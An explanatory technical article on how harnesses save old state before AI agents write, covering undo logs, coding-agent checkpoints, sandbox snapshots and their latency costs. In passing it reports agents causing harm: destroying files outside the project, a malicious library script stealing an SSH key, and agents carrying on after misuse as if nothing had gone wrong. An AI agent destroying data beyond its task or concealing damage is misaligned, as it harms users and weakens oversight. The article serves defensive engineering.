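# Saving the old state before an AI agent writes: costs and consistency problems

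## What is saved before an agent writes, and why?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by acting on files, databases and online services. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, runs the actions requested in that text and returns the results, and the model then picks its next step. Each action, such as running a command, editing a file or updating a database row, is a tool call. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for rolling agents back, divides what tool calls can change into two kinds. Local state is the files and running processes on a machine. Remote state belongs to a service elsewhere, and the agent can reach it only through that service's interface.

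Agents make mistakes, and often nobody reads a command before it runs. One remedy is to make the change reversible by having a program save a copy of the old value before a write replaces it. The copy is called a before-image, reading and storing it is called capture, and replacing the current value with it is called a restore. The vocabulary comes from databases. *A novel recovery mechanism enabling fine-granularity locking and fast, REDO-only recovery* (2014) describes older databases that logged before-images and after-images of whole blocks of data.

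Suppose a shop's database lists a product at 40 and an agent changes the price to 35. The harness's log will contain the tool call, something like "set price to 35". That is enough to repeat the change but not to reverse it, because the call doesn't include the old price. An undo log saves the old value so that the change can be reversed. In the simple form described in UNSW's *Undo Logging*, a university course page, each entry records the transaction, the item (here, the product's price) and the old value (40), but not the new value.

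Gray (1981) recalls in *The Transaction Concept* that early systems read a master file from cards or tape and wrote a complete new one, so the old master survived every run. Disks let programs change part of a file, and most systems began overwriting data in place because it was faster. After that, an old value survived only if a program had copied it first.

Databases save old values before a write, but for a narrower purpose than an agent's user has in mind. They do it to back out of a transaction that fails halfway. A transaction is a group of writes that either all take effect (commit) or leave no trace. Gray, McJones and colleagues report in *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager* that, in their experience, about 97 percent of transactions succeed, and that wrong input and user cancellation cause almost all the failures. After a commit, the only way back is a compensating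 action, which is a new transaction that counteracts the old one. SQLite, a database engine that runs inside other programs, even deletes its file of old data at the moment of commit in its standard rollback mode.

An agent's mistake often comes to light only after the transaction has committed. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, ran update queries through a database tool of the kind agents use. Each update had committed before the tool returned its result, so a rollback command issued afterwards had no open transaction to reverse. A before-image for an agent therefore has to be kept after the transaction that made the write ends.

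### Which writes need one

Some writes destroy information and some do not.

| Write | What undo needs beyond the command |
|---|---|
| Set a price to 35 | The old price |
| Delete a file | The file's whole content |
| Set every price above 35 to 35 | The old price of each product changed, and the list of those products |
| Add 5 to a counter | Nothing: subtract 5 |
| Create a new file | Nothing: delete it |
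| Insert a row whose number the database picks | The number, which the database's reply may contain |

After the bulk update has lowered every price above 35 to 35, searching for prices above 35 no longer finds the rows it changed, and a product that always cost 35 looks the same as one that used to cost 90. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of DROP DATABASE, after which nothing can reconstruct what the command removed.

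Even the easy cases have conditions. Subtracting 5 reverses an addition of 5 only if the counter didn't hit a ceiling. If a counter at 98 stops at 100, subtracting 5 leaves it at 95. Deleting a file reverses its creation only if the file was new, and many tools that create files also overwrite existing ones. The harness therefore has to check whether the file exists before the write, and record it if it doesn't. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that logs each file operation as a create, a modify or a delete, along with the content from before it. Its undo command deletes created files and restores the saved content of the others.

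*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) tries to undo actions using only the recorded calls. Its software logs each tool call, looks up a matching compensating action, and fills in that action's parameters from the inputs and outputs of the original call. This works when the agent creates an item, because the reply usually contains the new item's number, but not for the price change, where the input is 35 and the output is probably just "OK". Undoing the price change this way would require the tool's developer to make it return the old price as well.

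Lyu and colleagues draw a related distinction that affects overhead. A blind write sets the state to a value that does not depend on the old one, as when an agent sets a price or deletes an entry. A read-modify-write builds on the earlier state, as when an agent adds 5 or appends a line. Repeating a write usually shows which kind it is. Setting the price to 35 twice leaves it at 35, while adding 5 twice adds 10. This distinction differs slightly from the one between writes that need a before-image and writes that do not. Halving a whole number and rounding down is a read-modify-write, but undoing it still requires a before-image, because 6 and 7 both become 3.

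A read-modify-write computes the new value from the old one, so either the agent or the database has to read the old value anyway. Whichever does the reading could also keep a copy, with little overhead beyond storage. A blind write sets a new value without using the old one. For example, an agent instructed to set a price to 35 has no reason to look up the current price. Saving the old value therefore adds a read that is needed only for undo, and for a remote service that can mean an extra trip across the network.

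Even when an agent writes without first reading the old value, the storage system underneath may still read it. A disk can change only a whole sector at a time, so replacing a few bytes means reading the sector, altering it and writing it back. SQLite also reads from the database before writing to it. The old value therefore passes through the database's memory anyway, which is one reason capturing it inside a storage system can take less work than capturing it from outside.

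### How much to save at a time

The smallest useful unit to save is a single field, here the old price of 40, plus a key that identifies the product. In MySQL's *Bug #14068 RBR*, a discussion of what that database should write to its change log, a contributor proposed a "reversible" format containing just the key and the changed columns, both before and after. A log's "before image" doesn't always include the old values. MariaDB, a related database, has a setting called *binlog_row_image* whose MINIMAL option normally puts only the key in the before image and only the changed columns in the after image. For the price change, the log would then hold the product's number and the new price of 35, but not the old price of 40.

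MariaDB's default option, FULL, saves the entire row, including the product's name, price, stock count and every other column. SQLite saves pages, which are fixed-size blocks of the database file. Coding agents mostly save files. Cline, another coding agent, saves the project's directory tree after every tool use by committing it to a shadow repository, a store of versions separate from the user's own. The copy made after one step serves as the before-image for the next, as long as nothing else changes the files in between. The largest unit saved is the sandbox, the isolated environment in which a harness can run an agent's commands. Planarian saves the sandbox's files and the memory of its running processes. It uses copy-on-write storage, which shares unchanged data between versions, to avoid copying every file each time.

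Saving a larger unit of data takes less foresight. To save a single field, a program must know in advance which field will change, whereas a snapshot of the sandbox contains the old value whatever the command does to the files inside. But restoring a larger unit can also undo changes that should be kept. If a program restores a whole row to recover the old price, it also restores the old stock count, which will be three too high if the shop has sold three items since the save.

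Even a large snapshot does not cover everything. Guo and colleagues describe a data-cleaning agent that updates a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. A sandbox snapshot contains the report but not the database, so rolling back only the sandbox leaves the report inconsistent with the database.

### Where capture happens

The tool that makes a change can also save the old state first. According to Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, the company's kit for building agents backs up a file before the Write, Edit or NotebookEdit tool modifies it. Lyu and colleagues build every tool in three parts: "prepare" saves whatever the undo will need, "exec" makes the change, and "reverse" is a script that restores the earlier state. For DROP DATABASE, "prepare" dumps the tables and their rows. For a command that sets how many copies of a service a cluster should run, "prepare" must save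 the previous number, which the command does not contain. In a trial on 71 administration tasks, an agent that built tools on request produced 12 tools that write, and all 12 had an executable reverse.

When an agent's editing tools save the old state, they miss changes made any other way. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, its checkpoints do not cover a shell command's changes to a file unless an editing tool had already modified that file in the main conversation. They also normally miss the user's manual edits and edits from other sessions running at the same time.

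A proxy, a program between the harness and a service, catches every call that passes through it. Planarian's proxy surrounds a statement in SQL, the standard language for database commands, with two more. One saves the rows that the original statement is about to change or delete, and the other records the keys of any rows it adds, since undoing an addition takes only the key. The proxy must be able to interpret each kind of request, and the prototype handles only SQL. It refuses any request that it cannot make reversible. RAC does the opposite by default, treating a tool as free of side effects if it finds no compensating action for it. Refusal will block some harmless calls, but it is clearly safer for important data, because RAC also treats a harmful tool as harmless if the tool's entry is missing from its list.

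The remaining option is to save the old state in the storage system. MariaDB's *Flashback* reverses changes using the log that the database already writes. It turns insertions into deletions and deletions into insertions, and for updates it swaps the before-image and the after-image. It covers writes from every program, not only agents, and requires no change to the harness. However, it needs full row images in the log and does not support DROP, TRUNCATE or ALTER, so it cannot undo some of the most destructive commands an agent could issue.

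### What makes a capture useful

A saved copy of the old state is useful only if it covers everything the write changes, holds the exact values the write replaced, is in durable storage before the write happens, and can be restored without harming later work.

The saved state can omit things that few people would think to check. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way to undo a commit in Git, the version-control system. When a merge of two lines of work had been pending, the undo restored the files, the staging area and the branch position, but lost the markers of the unfinished merge in both test cases. A price change could also have effects that are easy to miss, such as a new "last modified" date, a recalculated total or an automatic email to customers.

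The saved value must be the one in place immediately before the agent writes. Suppose the harness reads a price of 40, and a colleague raises it to 42 before the agent's write. The saved 40 is then out of date, and restoring it would erase the colleague's change. To prevent this, Planarian saves the old value and makes the write in one database transaction, and SQLite allows only one process at a time to prepare a write. Plain files and web services often lack such a convenient mechanism.

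University of Washington's *Transactions*, a set of course slides, states the old durability rule that the log record "must be written to disk before the new value". If the old value of 40 is saved first, a crash before the write leaves a harmless spare copy, but if the write comes first, a crash before the save loses the 40. SQLite flushes its copy of the old pages to disk before it changes the database file, and this flush and the flush of the new data take up most of the time of a commit.

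Agent tools are not always so strict. OpenDev's undo uses a list in memory, and the agent continues even if the copy on disk fails. This is acceptable for quick corrections during a session but does not protect against a crash. Waghmare and Sufi require confirmation, before the call, that the old state was captured. Without it, the action no longer counts as restorable, and in their tests, the edit did not go ahead when capture was unavailable.

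Restoring the saved copy can erase later work. In the same study, restoring the whole file erased a later edit to a different paragraph in all four test files. A more cautious procedure, which restored a file only if it had not changed since the agent's edit, kept the later work but left the agent's mistake in place.

Restoring an old value also requires permission to write it, and changes only the stored state. If a customer has already bought the product at 35, setting the price back to 40 corrects the listing but doesn't change the sale. Gray called actions that nobody can undo "real" and gave the cash dispenser as an example. Lyu and colleagues put sending emails and making payments in this class, and their system delays these calls until every agent earlier in its fixed order has committed.

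## How can a tool know in advance what a write will change?

A program can save an old value before a write only if it knows which value the write will replace. An action's write set is everything the action changes, whether or not the call specifies it. When an agent sets the price of one product, the call specifies almost all of the write set, but the full write set of a shell command often can't be known until the command has finished and the old values are gone.

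*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), which presents a design for a shell that takes instructions in plain language, includes a short script that deletes every file in a folder except those open in the text editor Vim. The script names none of the files it deletes. To list them in advance, a harness would have to look through the folder and apply the script's own tests, which is most of what running the script involves. The list would also be wrong if someone closed a file in Vim before the script ran.

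It is even harder to tell from a build command what will change. `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust program, also runs scripts from the libraries the program uses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious library whose script reads the user's SSH key and changes the user's shell configuration, although the command is the same as for a harmless build. Well-behaved tools have side effects too. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* gives the example of `npm install`, which installs JavaScript libraries and can rewrite the file that lists their exact versions.

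The changes from an SQL update are easier to predict, because the statement contains the rule that picks the rows. For "set every price above 35 to 35", the harness can first select and save the rows with a price above 35, as Planarian's proxy does. Alternatively, in PostgreSQL 18, an UPDATE can end with a RETURNING clause that lists the old and new price of each row it changed. If the harness runs the update in an open transaction, it can store those old prices before it commits. But the clause covers only the table named in the statement, so it misses any changes made to other tables, such as a table of totals, by a trigger, which is code that the database runs automatically when a row changes.

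A DELETE statement can also remove rows from tables it doesn't name. Suppose the shop's database ties each order to a customer with the rule ON DELETE CASCADE. Deleting a customer then deletes that customer's orders, and perhaps the lines of each order. A tool that selects the rows matching the DELETE statement finds only the customer. To find the rest, it has to read the database's foreign keys, the declared links between tables, and follow them from table to table. MySQL allows up to 30 tables in such a chain by default.

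For years, MySQL's row-by-row change log did not record child rows deleted by a cascade because, according to Oracle, which develops MySQL, its storage engine InnoDB carried out cascades internally. An undo tool working from that log would have restored the customer without the orders. Version 9.6 moved cascades to a layer that logs them, although a startup setting can still restore the old behaviour. A trigger that copies deleted orders to an archive table also missed orders deleted by a cascade, because before version 9.7 cascaded deletes did not run the child table's triggers. Oracle shows this with a small example in which the audit table stays empty. Administrators can now make cascaded deletes run these triggers, but the option is off by default.

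### Where current coding agents draw the line

Most coding agents save the old state for tools whose calls name the file to be changed, and for few others. Claude Code's editing tools each take a path, which the harness can use to identify the file to back up, but a Bash command comes with no such path.

Anthropic's documentation of this gap has changed. An older page, *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, says the system does not cover any changes made through Bash. The current page for developers adds the exception for files that an editing tool has also modified. The exception makes sense because the backup holds the whole file. If Edit changes a settings file and `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place, then changes it again, restoring the backup removes both changes. But Anthropic's current guide to the `/rewind` command still says that rewinding cannot undo Bash changes, and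 that is the safer assumption.

Rewinding does not undo every edit made through the right tools. It usually leaves in place edits by a subagent, a second agent that the main one starts for part of a job. According to the older page, it also does not cover network files or the creation, moving or deletion of directories.

Links cause a subtler problem because the file that changes may have names other than the path in the call. A symbolic link points to another file, and a hard link is a second name for the same file. Anthropic reports that rewinding now skips both kinds, but before version 2.1.216 it wrote and deleted through them. Skipping is safer, but it leaves the agent's edit in place. Linked files are common in projects that use the package manager pnpm, which hard-links library files into the project.

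In Nous Research's Hermes Agent, certain shell commands trigger a checkpoint. The company's *Checkpoints and /rollback* lists several, including `rm`, `mv`, `cp`, `sed -i`, `dd`, output redirects and `git reset`. The harness saves the project directory to a shadow repository without trying to work out which files the command will change. It does this at most once per directory in each turn of the conversation.

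The list of commands that trigger a save is incomplete. It doesn't include `make`, `cargo build` or `npm install`. If a build deletes source files, a fresh copy exists only if a listed command or a file edit came earlier in the same turn. An earlier version of the list from April, in Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* (2026), lacks `cp`, `rmdir`, `install` and `dd`, which have since been added. Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness in the filters that harnesses use to block dangerous commands. A file can be deleted with `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other commands, so a list of command names will always miss some.

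In April Hermes took checkpoints by default. Now users have to turn them on, because most never roll back and the store takes up considerable space. Even with checkpoints on, some files are not recoverable:

- **Nested Git repositories.** If the project contains another Git repository, the checkpoint may store only a reference to one of its commits. Uncommitted edits and untracked files inside it are lost. Hermes refuses a full rollback to such a checkpoint, though it can still restore other files one at a time.
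- **Files in containers.** When commands run in a container such as Docker, the paths belong to the container and not to the host. Hermes takes no checkpoints of them.
- **Excluded folders.** Checkpoints leave out folders such as `node_modules` and `build`, very large directories, and files above a size limit.

By default, Hermes restores only files whose current content matches what its own file tools last wrote, to protect the user's edits. It checks this against a record of changes made by the file tools, which does not include changes made by shell commands. By this description, if `sed -i` damages a file, Hermes will treat the damage as a hand edit and skip the file unless the user asks for a full restore.

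### Declaring the write set

One solution is for a tool's developer to declare what the tool changes. CoAgent, a system by Lyu and colleagues, depends on these declarations. They argue that a framework cannot work out what a call will change from the call itself, because the effects can go beyond the arguments. For example, `kubectl apply` submits a desired configuration to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs services, and the cluster then makes further changes to match it.

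CoAgent doesn't let its working agents use Bash directly. An agent that needs a new action asks a second agent, the ToolSmith, which may inspect the target system but not change it. The ToolSmith lists what the action reads and writes and builds the tool in the three parts introduced earlier. For dropping a database called foo, the steps are:

1. The working agent fills in the database's name, and the framework assembles the command, so that the command can name only a declared object.
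2. Immediately before the change, "prepare" dumps foo's table definitions and rows into a temporary directory.
3. "exec" runs DROP DATABASE.
4. If the framework has to undo the action, it runs "reverse", a self-contained script that rebuilds the database from the dump.
5. When the session commits, the framework clears the temporary directory, and the undo is no longer possible.

Suppose foo also held stored procedures, which are small programs kept inside the database, and the tool's author forgot them. "prepare" dumps the tables, "exec" drops everything, and "reverse" rebuilds a database without the procedures. Each step succeeds, so no error is reported. Other agents can also be misled. CoAgent notifies an agent when something it has read changes, but only for declared objects, so an agent that had read an undeclared one would keep using the old value. Lyu and colleagues' proof of correctness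 assumes that every action stays inside its declared write set. The reverse scripts in their trial could all run, but a script that runs may still restore only part of what changed.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls such a leftover "uncompensated residue", an effect that survives an aborted task because its undo was missing, never ran or was incomplete. It distinguishes this from the case where the undo works but an outside party has already reacted to the original change. No declaration by the tool's author could cover that reaction, so the paper's remedy is to control when the change becomes visible.

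Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, extend declaration from single tools to whole tasks. A task's footprint is all the state it reads and writes in the agent's context and local files, in the plan and task status kept by the orchestrator (the program that hands out tasks), and in external systems such as databases. They propose that agents declare their footprints or that the orchestrator infer them. Each task would carry an identifier, which every system it touches would record with the change. To abort the task, the orchestrator would look up its writes and reverse each one, restoring a snapshot where the system keeps versions and running a compensating action where it doesn't. Services would also declare whether each operation is read-only, repeatable or reversible, and what its inverse is.

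The researchers' own example shows how declarations can go wrong. A planner split a change to Django, a web framework, among several agents and gave each a separate part of the code. Two agents still wrote to the same test file, and one version silently replaced the other. The tests passed anyway. In a related experiment, the planner produced a correct parallel plan only after the researchers gave it the failed plan.

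Mraz and colleagues concede that nobody can determine a footprint in advance, and suggest inferring it by recording everything an agent observes through its tool calls and inputs. That record can reveal conflicts between tasks, but it comes too late for a before-image because the tool call has already run. It can also miss writes that the output doesn't mention. In 68 percent of the misuse reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The paper by Mraz and colleagues sets out a research programme, and much of what it proposes, including the cooperation of outside services, doesn't exist yet.

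### Trying the command first

A dry run shows what a command would do. Some tools have one built in, but it may not show which files would change. For example, `make -n` prints only the commands that a build would run. The alternative is to run the real command against a disposable layer. *Flowsh* (2026) does this with OverlayFS, a Linux filesystem that places a writable layer over existing files. The command can read its own changes, while the files underneath stay as they were. Flowsh then checks the layer to find which files the command created, modified or deleted, and either applies or discards the changes. It detects changes to protected files even when the command reached them through a link.

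Applying the staged result is better than rerunning the command, because a script can behave differently the second time. But other programs cannot see the changes until the harness applies them, as Gyawali and colleagues point out, and changes to special system files, such as those under `/proc`, don't take effect at all. A trial run also cannot contain requests to outside services, so a script that sends an email or deletes a remote record does so for real.

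YoloFS, a filesystem, holds back an agent's changes in a similar way until the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a code formatter, also destroyed files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in 1 task. When YoloFS showed it a list of changed files after each command, it found and reversed the damage in 8. It treated the changes in the other 3 as normal, including those made by a deployment script that deleted the source folder after copying it, but the user could still reject them. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short. A deleted file would be easier to overlook in the longer list from a large build.

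### Saving more than is needed

If the write set is unknown, the harness can save everything that might be in it. Hermes and Cline do this with a project directory. The method fails when a command writes outside the saved area, as agents' commands often do. Zhong and colleagues studied 207 cases of harm or demonstrated attack, and 42 percent involved files outside the project, though some of these were leaked secrets, which no before-image could repair. Git-based copies also tend to leave out files that the user has told Git to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. The saved history sits in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

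A snapshot of the whole filesystem would also catch writes outside the project.

### Catching each write as it happens

A filesystem handles every request to open, rename or delete a file, so it can save the old version of each file at that moment. Gyawali and colleagues propose an "inverse overlay" that works this way. The command changes the real files directly, and the overlay keeps the old version of each file the command modifies. Other programs can read the changes at once, and the user can still undo them much later. For local files, the tool therefore doesn't need to predict what a write will change, whether the change comes from an editor, a build script or a subagent.

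YoloFS works at the same point but leaves the originals in place and puts the new versions elsewhere. The harness lets each shell command access the disk only through YoloFS, so a command cannot bypass it by using a different program or path. This covers changes made through Bash as well as those made with editing tools, but it requires a Linux kernel module, which is more to install and trust than a backup inside an editing tool.

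Neither design can save state outside the files it handles. When an agent deletes a customer record through a database client, the client only sends a message to the database server, which makes the change. The server is a separate process that normally runs outside the agent's view of the disk, so the filesystem layer has nothing to save. The same is true of any request to a web service. Gyawali and colleagues would therefore block network access by default and let the user allow it for particular commands, but their layer cannot undo changes those commands make over the network.

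## How much time does reading before writing add?

A harness has to save the old value before the write replaces it, so the agent's step takes longer. For one write, the extra time has three parts:

added time = R + S/B + D

R is the wait for the store to find the old value and begin its reply. S is the size of the old value and B is the connection speed, so S/B is the transfer time. D is the time to save the copy to durable storage. The write has to wait for all three steps so that a crash can't lose the old value.

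Which step takes longest depends mostly on the size of the data. Suppose the shop's database answers in 40 milliseconds, the connection carries 10 megabytes a second, and the harness needs 5 milliseconds to flush a small file to disk. Saving a 2-kilobyte product record then takes about 45 milliseconds, most of it spent waiting for the reply. Saving a 50-megabyte product video takes more than 5 seconds, most of it spent on the transfer. The harness can therefore save the most time on small records by sending fewer requests, and on large files by avoiding the transfer, for instance by having the store make the copy itself.

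Many web services also limit how often a client may call them. Suppose an agent has to change 200 records through an API (a service's interface for programs) that allows 100 requests a minute, evenly spaced. The changes alone take two minutes. If the harness reads each record first, it sends 400 requests and the job takes four minutes. A faster network or disk doesn't help, because the harness spends nearly all of that time waiting until the limit allows another request.

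This assumes that the service counts reads and writes towards the same limit and returns one record per request. If it can return 100 records per request, two requests fetch all the old values and the job takes only about a second longer than without capture. However, the saved value for the last record is about two minutes old by the time the agent writes to it, and somebody else may have changed the record since it was read.

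### When the harness already has the old value

Reading before writing adds almost no time when the agent has just read the item, as it must to cut a price by 10 percent. The harness can keep a copy of that reply, so the only added time is D.

A read can supply the before-image (the saved copy of the old state) only if it returns everything the write will replace. If a tool returned only the first 200 lines of a longer file, those lines aren't enough for a write that replaces the whole file. The harness should also save the tool's raw reply, since the model may later summarise or misquote it.

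For a blind write, the harness adds the full time of a read. How long that is relative to the write depends on how the store handles writes.

### Blind writes in log-structured stores

RocksDB, a storage engine that other databases build on, uses a log-structured merge tree. Cassandra, a database that spreads its data over many machines, uses a similar structure. A write goes into memory, and from time to time the store writes the collected changes to a new file on disk in one sequential pass, without altering the older files. The old price of 40 stays where it was, and the store determines which price is current when a query or a later merge of the files reads both.

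A write therefore doesn't need to find the old value, while a read may have to search several files. Adding a read to every write removes much of the advantage of this design. DataStax's *Storage engine*, a Cassandra documentation page, gives high latency, especially in a large distributed system, as one reason the database avoids reading before writing.

Cassandra does read before writing in a few exceptional cases, and its developers warn about them. Apache Cassandra's *Creating collections* recommends sets over lists and notes that some list insertions need a read first. Apache Cassandra's *Guardrail to disable read-before-write list operations* proposes a setting that would let administrators forbid list operations that need a read, such as replacing the element at a given position.

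Some log-structured systems already read the old record before every write to keep their indexes correct. If a database indexes customers by city and a customer moves, the system needs the old city to remove the outdated index entry. AsterixDB, Phoenix and MyRocks, which is built on RocksDB, all work this way. Capturing the old state for undo would need the same read, so measurements of these systems give some idea of how much time the read would add.

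Luo and Carey (2018), in *Efficient Data Ingestion and Query Processing for LSM-Based Storage Systems (Extended Version)*, loaded records of about 500 bytes into AsterixDB as fast as it would accept them, for six hours per test. Fetching the old record before each write gave the lowest throughput of the methods they compared. In a related test, the system looked up each new record's key to check for duplicates, and throughput fell quickly once the data outgrew memory, on both solid-state drives and hard disks. *On Performance Stability in LSM-based Storage Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) adds that when many writes are updates, the lookups can become the bottleneck instead of the writes.

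Few agents write at that rate. Even in Cassandra, an extra disk read will hardly slow an agent that changes one row every few seconds. The reads become a problem when an agent starts a bulk job, such as a script that overwrites ten million rows. Luo and Carey also found the lookups less of a burden when most updates went to recently written records, which were more likely to be in memory.

Inserts and increments can avoid the full read. A new record has no old value, so the harness only needs to check whether the key exists. Luo and Carey did this check with a separate index that holds only keys, which is small enough to stay in memory much longer, and throughput improved greatly. For increments, RocksDB can record "add 5" without reading the counter, and the harness has little reason to read it either, since subtracting 5 normally reverses the change. Some stores can also return the old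 value in their reply to the write.

### Reading inside the database

Planarian's SQL proxy avoids a separate trip for the old value by having the database save it. The proxy takes the place of the database's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface through which agents call tools. For an UPDATE that sets every price above 35 to 35, it works like this:

1. The harness sends the UPDATE to the proxy, which handles one request at a time.
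2. The proxy adds a statement before the UPDATE that saves the rows with a price above 35 in a separate table.
3. The original UPDATE changes the prices.
4. A third statement records the keys of the rows that the UPDATE affected.
5. The database runs all three as one transaction, so either all of them take effect or none does.
6. After the transaction succeeds, the proxy adds a compensating action to its undo log.

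To roll back, the proxy applies the logged actions from the newest to the oldest.

The old rows and the change commit together, so the change can't survive a crash without the old rows. A crash between steps 5 and 6 could still cause trouble, because the change would have taken effect without an entry in the undo log.

Guo and colleagues tested the proxy on 50 database tasks. They recorded an agent's requests to a PostgreSQL database, then replayed them with and without Planarian. The Planarian runs included a snapshot after every request and a rollback of both the sandbox and the database. The round trip for a request took 1.3 times as long, but the added SQL accounted for less than 0.3 percent of the total time. The whole system added about 3 percent, mostly from the rollbacks and from snapshots that the agent had to wait for.

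The total time rose by less than 0.3 percent because the agent spent very little of it on the database. Each request took 30 percent longer, so requests originally took up at most about 1 percent of the total. In a job that spends half its time on database requests, the same slowdown would add about 15 percent. A statement that changes a million rows may slow down by more than 30 percent, because the database has to save a million old rows.

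### Copying the workspace before each command

When the harness copies whole directories, the added time depends mostly on their size. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a sandbox that copies the agent's workspace before any command that might change it. On a Python project of about 250 megabytes, `pip install`, which installs Python libraries, took 4.69 seconds on its own and 6.51 seconds in the sandbox. Copying the files accounted for most of the extra 1.82 seconds. The paper reports an overhead of 14.5 percent, but 1.82 seconds is 39 percent of 4.69 seconds.

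The copy takes equally long whatever the command does, so a percentage isn't very informative here. The same copy before a `sed -i` that finishes in 10 milliseconds would make the step more than 180 times as long. The delay also grows with the size of the project. At the speed in Yan's test, copying 5 gigabytes would add more than half a minute to every such command.

Yan's sandbox deletes the copy as soon as the command succeeds, so it can reverse an installation that fails halfway but not a command that runs without error and deletes the wrong file. A user is more likely to discover the second kind of mistake later.

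The test machine stored its files on ZFS, a filesystem that can take snapshots without copying the files. Yan made ordinary copies anyway, so the prototype would run on other filesystems.

### Saving while the model is generating

An agent's sandbox is idle for much of the time. After each tool call, the harness sends the result to the model and waits for the next instruction. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, a paper about a system for saving the state of agent sandboxes, measured this wait for three coding agents. The medians ranged from 1.8 to 3.7 seconds. If the harness saves the state during the wait, the agent is held up only by whatever part of the capture is left when the model's answer arrives:

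delay = max(0, C − W)

Capturing the old state while the agent waits for the model delays the agent only if the capture takes longer than the wait. With a 3-second wait, a 0.7-second capture adds no delay, and a 5-second capture adds 2 seconds.

This suits snapshots better than small before-images, because the harness doesn't receive the model's request until the wait ends and can't pick out the one price to save before then.

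Planarian takes its snapshots in this gap. A background process freezes the programs in the sandbox, saves the memory that has changed since the last snapshot, and takes a ZFS snapshot of the files. A lock delays any new tool call until the snapshot is complete. The freeze also pauses anything the agent left running, such as a test server, for as long as the snapshot takes.

Guo and colleagues compared Planarian with full snapshots, which export all of the sandbox's process memory and file changes. On nine system-administration tasks, Planarian added 1 percent to the running time and full snapshots added 20 percent. On 16 tasks about building and configuring software, Planarian added less than 3 percent and full snapshots added 59 percent. Saving and restoring full snapshots took about 24 times as long as Planarian there, often too long to finish during the wait.

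In a third test, an agent explored several solutions to each task and called the model twice at each step. Full snapshots took ten times as long as Planarian's, but the whole run was only 9 percent slower because most of the snapshot work happened during the longer wait for the model.

DeltaBox, a sandbox that records only what has changed since the last snapshot, is faster still. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) report an average of 10.83 milliseconds per snapshot on coding tasks, all of it during the wait for the model's response. Three systems that take snapshots of whole virtual machines took 0.57 to 1.31 seconds on the same tasks. Dong and colleagues then replayed searches in which the agent kept returning to earlier states. Saving and restoring added 1 to 2 percent to the time with DeltaBox, and 64 to 104 percent with two of the virtual machine systems, E2B and CubeSandbox.

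The 10.83 milliseconds don't include writing the process's memory to disk. DeltaBox makes a frozen copy of the process in memory, and a background job later writes that copy to disk. If the machine crashes before the job finishes, the newest snapshot may be lost.

Crab avoids that risk by putting a small program between the agent and the model. The program passes on the agent's request, starts a snapshot if one is needed, and holds back the model's answer until the snapshot is complete and safely stored. DeltaBox's faster method is usually enough for undoing an agent's mistake on a working machine, but Crab's method is better if the snapshot also has to survive a crash.

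### When the wait is too short

The harness can hide the capture time only if there is a pause between tool calls, and sometimes there isn't one. In Planarian's database test, the harness sometimes sent several requests in a row without calling the model, so each request had to wait for the snapshot before it to finish. An agent can also write a script that makes 200 changes in a single tool call. The harness can save the state before the script starts, but there is no pause between the changes for it to save the state again.

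Faster models also shorten the wait for a response, leaving less time to take a snapshot without delaying the agent. In Crab's tests, a snapshot of files alone usually took 20 to 100 milliseconds, while one that included process memory took 700 to 1,000. Both fit into a 1.8-second wait. If the model responded five times as fast, the wait would be 0.36 seconds, and the larger snapshot would delay the agent. Yan recommends small local models that can respond in under a second. Yan's 1.82-second copy would delay the agent even if it ran during that wait.

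Large captures cause the most trouble when many sandboxes share a machine, because they compete for the same disks. Wu and colleagues found that ZFS snapshots took at most 22 milliseconds each, even with many running at once. But saving the memory of 64 one-gigabyte processes at the same time took 47 seconds on a server with fast solid-state drives.

The table shows how this affected tasks that Claude Code carried out in a terminal. The first column of times is for runs without snapshots or failures. Each of the other runs included one crash and a recovery.

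| Sandboxes on the server | No snapshots, no crash | Full snapshot after every step | Crab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 107 s | 107 s | 108 s |
| 32 | 106 s | 146 s | 108 s |
| 64 | 111 s | 340 s | 111 s |
| 96 | 126 s | 476 s | 127 s |

With 16 sandboxes, taking a full snapshot after every step added no measurable time. With 64 or more, it was slower than running without snapshots and restarting the task after the crash, which took 169 seconds with 64 sandboxes and 201 seconds with 96. This slowdown is unlikely to affect a developer running one agent on a laptop, but it will affect a company running a hundred sandboxes on one server.

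Crab reduces the competition by choosing which snapshots to finish first. If a model's answer arrives before its agent's snapshot is finished, the agent has to wait, so Crab moves that snapshot ahead of those for agents whose models are still generating. Even with 96 sandboxes, at least half of the tasks lost no time waiting for snapshots, and 95 percent lost at most 3.65 percent of their running time.

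Captures take less time if they leave out process memory. That is reasonable if the user only wants to get files back, but programs that are still running may then hold data that no longer matches the files. It is a poor choice for recovering from a crash. In Wu and colleagues' terminal tests, restoring only the conversation and the files after a crash led to a correct result in 28 percent of tasks with one agent and 42 percent with another. Many of the tasks depended on background programs.

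### Skipping steps that change nothing

Crab adds so little time mainly because it takes few snapshots. Agents spend most of their steps reading files, searching and listing directories. If a step changes nothing, the last snapshot still matches the current state and the harness doesn't need another, but detecting that nothing has changed is difficult.

DeltaBox can use the text of an action's commands to determine whether it needs a normal snapshot. It treats an action as read-only if every command is on a list of harmless ones, such as `cat`, `grep`, and `sed` without `-i`, and nothing redirects output to a file. Every other action gets a normal snapshot, including any with a command that the system can't parse. On a typical coding task, this rule covered 77 percent of snapshots.

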